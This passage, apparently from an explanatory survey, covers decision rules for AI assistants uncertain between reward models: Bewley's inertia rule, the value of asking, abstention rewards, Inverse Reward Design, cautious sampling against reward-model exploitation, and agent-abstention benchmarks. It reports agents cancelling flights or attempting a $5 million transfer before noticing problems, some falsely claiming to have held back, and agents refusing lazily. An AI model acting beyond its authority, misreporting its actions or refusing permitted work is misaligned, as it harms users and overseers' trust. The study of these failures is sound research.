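Comparing each action with a default avoids the problem of the zero. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that first circulated in 1986, proposes that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. As in Maximality, preferring an alternative means that it has a higher expected value under every probability function in the set. For a default d, the system may switch to π only if

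V(π, w) > V(d, w) for every w in W.

Bewley also requires the chosen option to be maximal. If asking is the default, archiving passes the comparison with it because archiving scores 0.3 higher under model 1 and 0.1 higher under model 2. Deletion fails because it scores 5.4 lower than asking under model 2, although it scores 0.6 higher under model 1.

As with Maximality, these verdicts stay the same if we subtract 6 from model 1's scores. They also stay the same if we change either model's units, because W contains every weighting here.

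In one version of Bewley's theory, an option the person accepts becomes the new status quo. Each switch is then an improvement under every weighting, so a series of switches cannot end somewhere worse than it started. The assistant's action is therefore at least as good as the default, whichever of the two models is right.

Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. He says that choosing an option incomparable to the initial position would be equally rational. A developer who adopts the inertia rule is therefore adding a preference for the default that does not come from the reward models.

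The rule may also leave more than one action. Suppose the assistant could compress the files in place, which scores (0.5, 0.7). Compressing and archiving each beat asking under both models, but neither beats the other under both. The developer could choose the action with the largest guaranteed gain over the default, which is 0.2 for compressing and 0.1 for archiving. This is Γ-maximin with the default as its reference, so the choice again depends on the models' units.

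### Choosing the default

Leave compression aside and add the option of doing nothing, which scores (0, 0.6) because model 2 slightly prefers it to archiving. The outcome depends on which action is the default:

| Default | Actions better under both models | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | Archive | Archives |
| Archive | None | Archives |
| Delete | None | Deletes |
| Do nothing | None | Does nothing |

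If deletion is the default, the rule protects the action it previously blocked. This could easily happen in practice, because in Bewley's first version of the rule the status quo is whatever the person was already planning to do when a new option appeared. If an administrator has scheduled the folder for automatic deletion, deletion is the status quo, and the files are saved only if both models favour saving them. A developer who wants inertia to be safe should therefore pick a default whose consequences are tolerable under every candidate model, even if that means interrupting an existing plan.

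The system leaves its default only when Maximality rejects the default. If some weighting ranks the default first, no alternative can be better under every weighting, so the system never acts. The default, doing nothing, is best under model 2, so model 2 alone is enough to prevent any action. A faulty model that gives every action the same score can also block every change, because it can stop Maximality from rejecting anything.

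Adding candidate models can only make departing from the default harder. If ten models ranked an action and the default independently and at random, the probability that all ten would favour the action would be 1 in 1,024. Real reward models should agree more often than that, but a developer who adds many candidates for safety may end up with a system that does very little.

Inertia can also preserve a plan that someone made without foreseeing an option. In one of Bewley's examples, a person borrows against an income that will be either 3 or 5, and believes that the chance of the lower income is between one sixth and one third. If they ignore the possibility that insurance may become available, they may choose a loan for which buying insurance later is not better at every probability in that range. If they had planned for insurance, they could have borrowed slightly more and bought it if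 someone offered it, which would have given them a higher expected utility at every probability in the range. The pair of system updates discussed earlier raises a similar problem.

### What a question is worth

The score for asking may be too low if the reward models evaluate only the question and not what the assistant does with the answer. Suppose the user can say which model is right, and the interruption lowers the reward by 0.05 under both models. After hearing the answer, the assistant deletes if model 1 is right and archives if model 2 is right.

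| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest value | Largest shortfall from the best action without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.9 | −5 | −5 | 5.5 |
| Archive | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

E-admissibility and Maximality now permit all three actions, and asking is best for any w₁ between about 0.17 and 0.99. Minimax regret selects asking. Γ-maximin still selects archiving, because asking lowers the worst-case value by 0.05. Without that penalty, Γ-maximin would rank the two equally, although in the earlier coin example it rejected information that carried no penalty. If asking is the default, the assistant now always asks under Bewley's rule, because neither other action is better under both models.

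Before subtracting the penalty for asking, the question is worth 0.3w₁ to an assistant that would otherwise archive and 5.5(1 − w₁) to one that would otherwise delete. With equal weights, these values are 0.15 and 2.75. A question that adds little for a cautious system can therefore be essential for a reckless one.

When the permitted set has more than one member, the assistant has a natural reason to ask, but asking every time would produce too many questions. If two permitted archive formats never differ by more than 0.01 under either model, asking can improve the result by at most 0.01, which is less than the penalty for interrupting. The assistant should ask only when the answer could change its action and improve the result by enough to offset that penalty. One answer may also settle several cases. If it applies to 20 folders, the penalty per folder falls to 0.0025, and the assistant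 can use the same judgement across all those menus, which avoids the inconsistency of picking separately from each.

The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with the same probability whichever model is right. With equal weights, asking and following the answer beats archiving only if that probability is below about 3.4%. At 10%, the average reward under model 2 would be −0.10, because the user would sometimes approve a deletion they later regretted. For an irreversible action, a developer may need to require a second confirmation or a waiting period.

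The system could also consult something other than the user. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Xu and others (2026) that uses a reward model's uncertainty to send hard cases to a stronger language model acting as judge. This takes none of the user's time, but the judge may share the reward model's errors. Nakharutai and colleagues likewise suggest that an automatic second step could inspect the shortlist that their budgeted rules return.

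### Rewards for abstaining

Some developers train systems to abstain by giving abstention its own reward. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a language model can stop at any token and trigger a fallback, such as a refusal or a handover to another system. Stopping earns a fixed reward, which the developer can adjust to control how often the model abstains.

*TIAR* (2026) examines a reward scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer is right with probability p, attempting it earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better when p is below 50%. This confidence threshold is the same for easy and hard questions, so the paper proposes an abstention reward that varies with the success rate.

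A threshold of 50% would be far too low for the files. Compared with archiving, deleting them gains 0.3 if model 1 is right and loses 5.5 if model 2 is right, so deletion is justified only if model 1 has a weight of at least about 94.8%. A developer who uses one abstention reward for every action ignores how much harm a mistake would do.

Setting the reward for refusing too high causes a different problem. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, warns of "lazy refusal", because refusing is easier than a multi-step search. It sets the basic reward for refusing at 1 − p^γ, where p is an estimate of the agent's chance of success. If γ = 0.5, a 36% chance counts as 0.6, so refusing earns only 0.4 and the agent has a reason to try. A further penalty discourages the agent from settling into a single kind of response.

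These three methods use one estimate of success or reward. They do not measure disagreement between reward models, though a developer could use such disagreement to decide when to reward abstaining more.

### Risk-averse planning in new surroundings

A robot may need to be cautious because its surroundings contain something that its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of as a complete statement of it. Its model of the designer is

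P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × E),

where E is the expected true reward, in the training environment, of a robot that follows the written reward. The number β measures how good the robot assumes the designer to be at writing rewards.

The paper tests this in Lavaland, a grid with dirt, grass and targets. Lava appears only after training, so the penalty for lava has no effect on E. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about that penalty, and the robot's belief about it stays at the prior. Reward functions with no lava penalty and ones with a prohibitive penalty both remain candidates.

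Suppose two candidate reward functions both subtract 0.1 for every step, but only one subtracts a further 10 for each cell of lava crossed. A five-step path across one cell of lava scores −0.5 or −10.5, while a nine-step path around it scores −0.9 under both functions. Γ-maximin selects the path around the lava because its worst score is higher. E-admissibility and Maximality permit both paths, just as they permitted deletion.

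*Inverse Reward Design* reports that inferring the reward and then planning cautiously did much better than following the written reward literally. In its illustration, the literal robot drives through lava and the cautious one avoids it. The method also helped when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training began to differ. The literal robot headed for cells that only one sensor registered as a target, while the cautious robot went to a target that both registered. In the harder versions of Lavaland, the robot had no lava detector and had to reason from raw observations.

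*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) notes that a planner can take the worst case separately for each state or once for the whole path. Suppose one reward function penalises red cells by 10, another penalises blue cells by 10, and a path crosses one red cell and one blue cell. The worst case for the whole path is −10, since only one of the functions can be right, but the worst cases for the separate cells add up to −20. The floor of a policy differs from the floors of its individual outputs in the same way.

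A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that would have been useful. If a new kind of terrain might be worth 10 or −10, the robot always goes around it and never learns which. Asking the designer occasionally would help, for the same reason it helps with the files.

### Selecting among sampled answers

A developer can also apply caution without retraining, by sampling several answers and choosing among them. In best-of-n sampling, a larger n gives the system more chances to find an answer that the reward model overrates. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. reduced this problem by combining several reward models. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) uses a single reward model and limits how far the model's score can raise an answer's probability.

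Their method samples from

π(a) = π₀(a) · max(0, (R(a) − λ)/β),

where π₀ is the original language model, β sets the degree of caution, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the original model gives a poor answer 50% of the time, a good one 49% of the time and a faulty one 1% of the time. The reward model scores them at 0, 1 and 2, although the faulty answer is really worth nothing. With 500 samples, best-of-n returns the faulty answer more than 99% of the time. With β = 0.5, λ is 0.02, and the cautious method returns the good answer 96% of the time and the faulty one 4% of the time. Drawing more samples does not change those target probabilities.

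The method draws a batch of answers to estimate λ, then goes through them and accepts each with probability proportional to (R(a) − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. Huang and colleagues prove that the method's guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows. For best-of-n, the shortfall from the best achievable reward can grow in proportion to the square root of n, so 100 times as many samples can mean ten times the shortfall.

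They tested both methods on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder ones (MATH), and mathematics and chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU). The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, first for the cautious method and then for best-of-n with 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
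| Gemma, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The cautious method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the reported margins of error overlap in all except one, GSM8K with the smallest reward model. Huang and colleagues also used the best value of β for their method but did not tune n for best-of-n. The results support caution mainly when the reward model is weak and the number of samples is large.

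A developer with several reward models could instead apply Bewley's rule to the samples. The first sample would be the default, and the system would replace it only with an answer that every model scored higher. Huang and colleagues did not test this or any other rule for a set of reward models.

### Whether agents stop in time

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that use software tools recognise when not to act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that decides at random whether to act cannot score above 25%.

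The best of 17 language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but correctly abstained on only 59.1% of the tasks they should not have. They did worst when the evidence conflicted, handling an average of 28% of pairs correctly. They were no more likely to refuse when a task would change files or accounts than when it only required a report.

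Some agents acted before noticing the problem. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated balance was too low. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the action or delivered the result and then claimed to have held back.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a similar tendency in six models that plan actions for robots. They abstained on 41.3% of instructions that mentioned an absent object, but on only 2.6% of those that could have referred to more than one object, where they usually guessed. An ambiguous instruction resembles a permitted set with several members, so these models rarely asked when asking would have been most natural.

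Neither benchmark tests disagreement between reward models, but both suggest that developers should not rely on an agent to notice when it should ask. A separate program could hold every irreversible action until it had compared that action with the default. Liu and colleagues describe a related proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint blocks an action if the instructions are incomplete, the facts are unverified or the agent lacks authority. The checkpoint then asks for clarification, runs a limited check or hands the task over.

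All the experimental results in this section come from gridworlds, question sets or simulated environments. None of the studies reports how a system in ordinary use behaves when its reward models disagree, or how its users respond to repeated questions. Users who see many requests for confirmation may start approving them without reading them, and in the file example an error rate of 4% would be enough to make asking worse than archiving.
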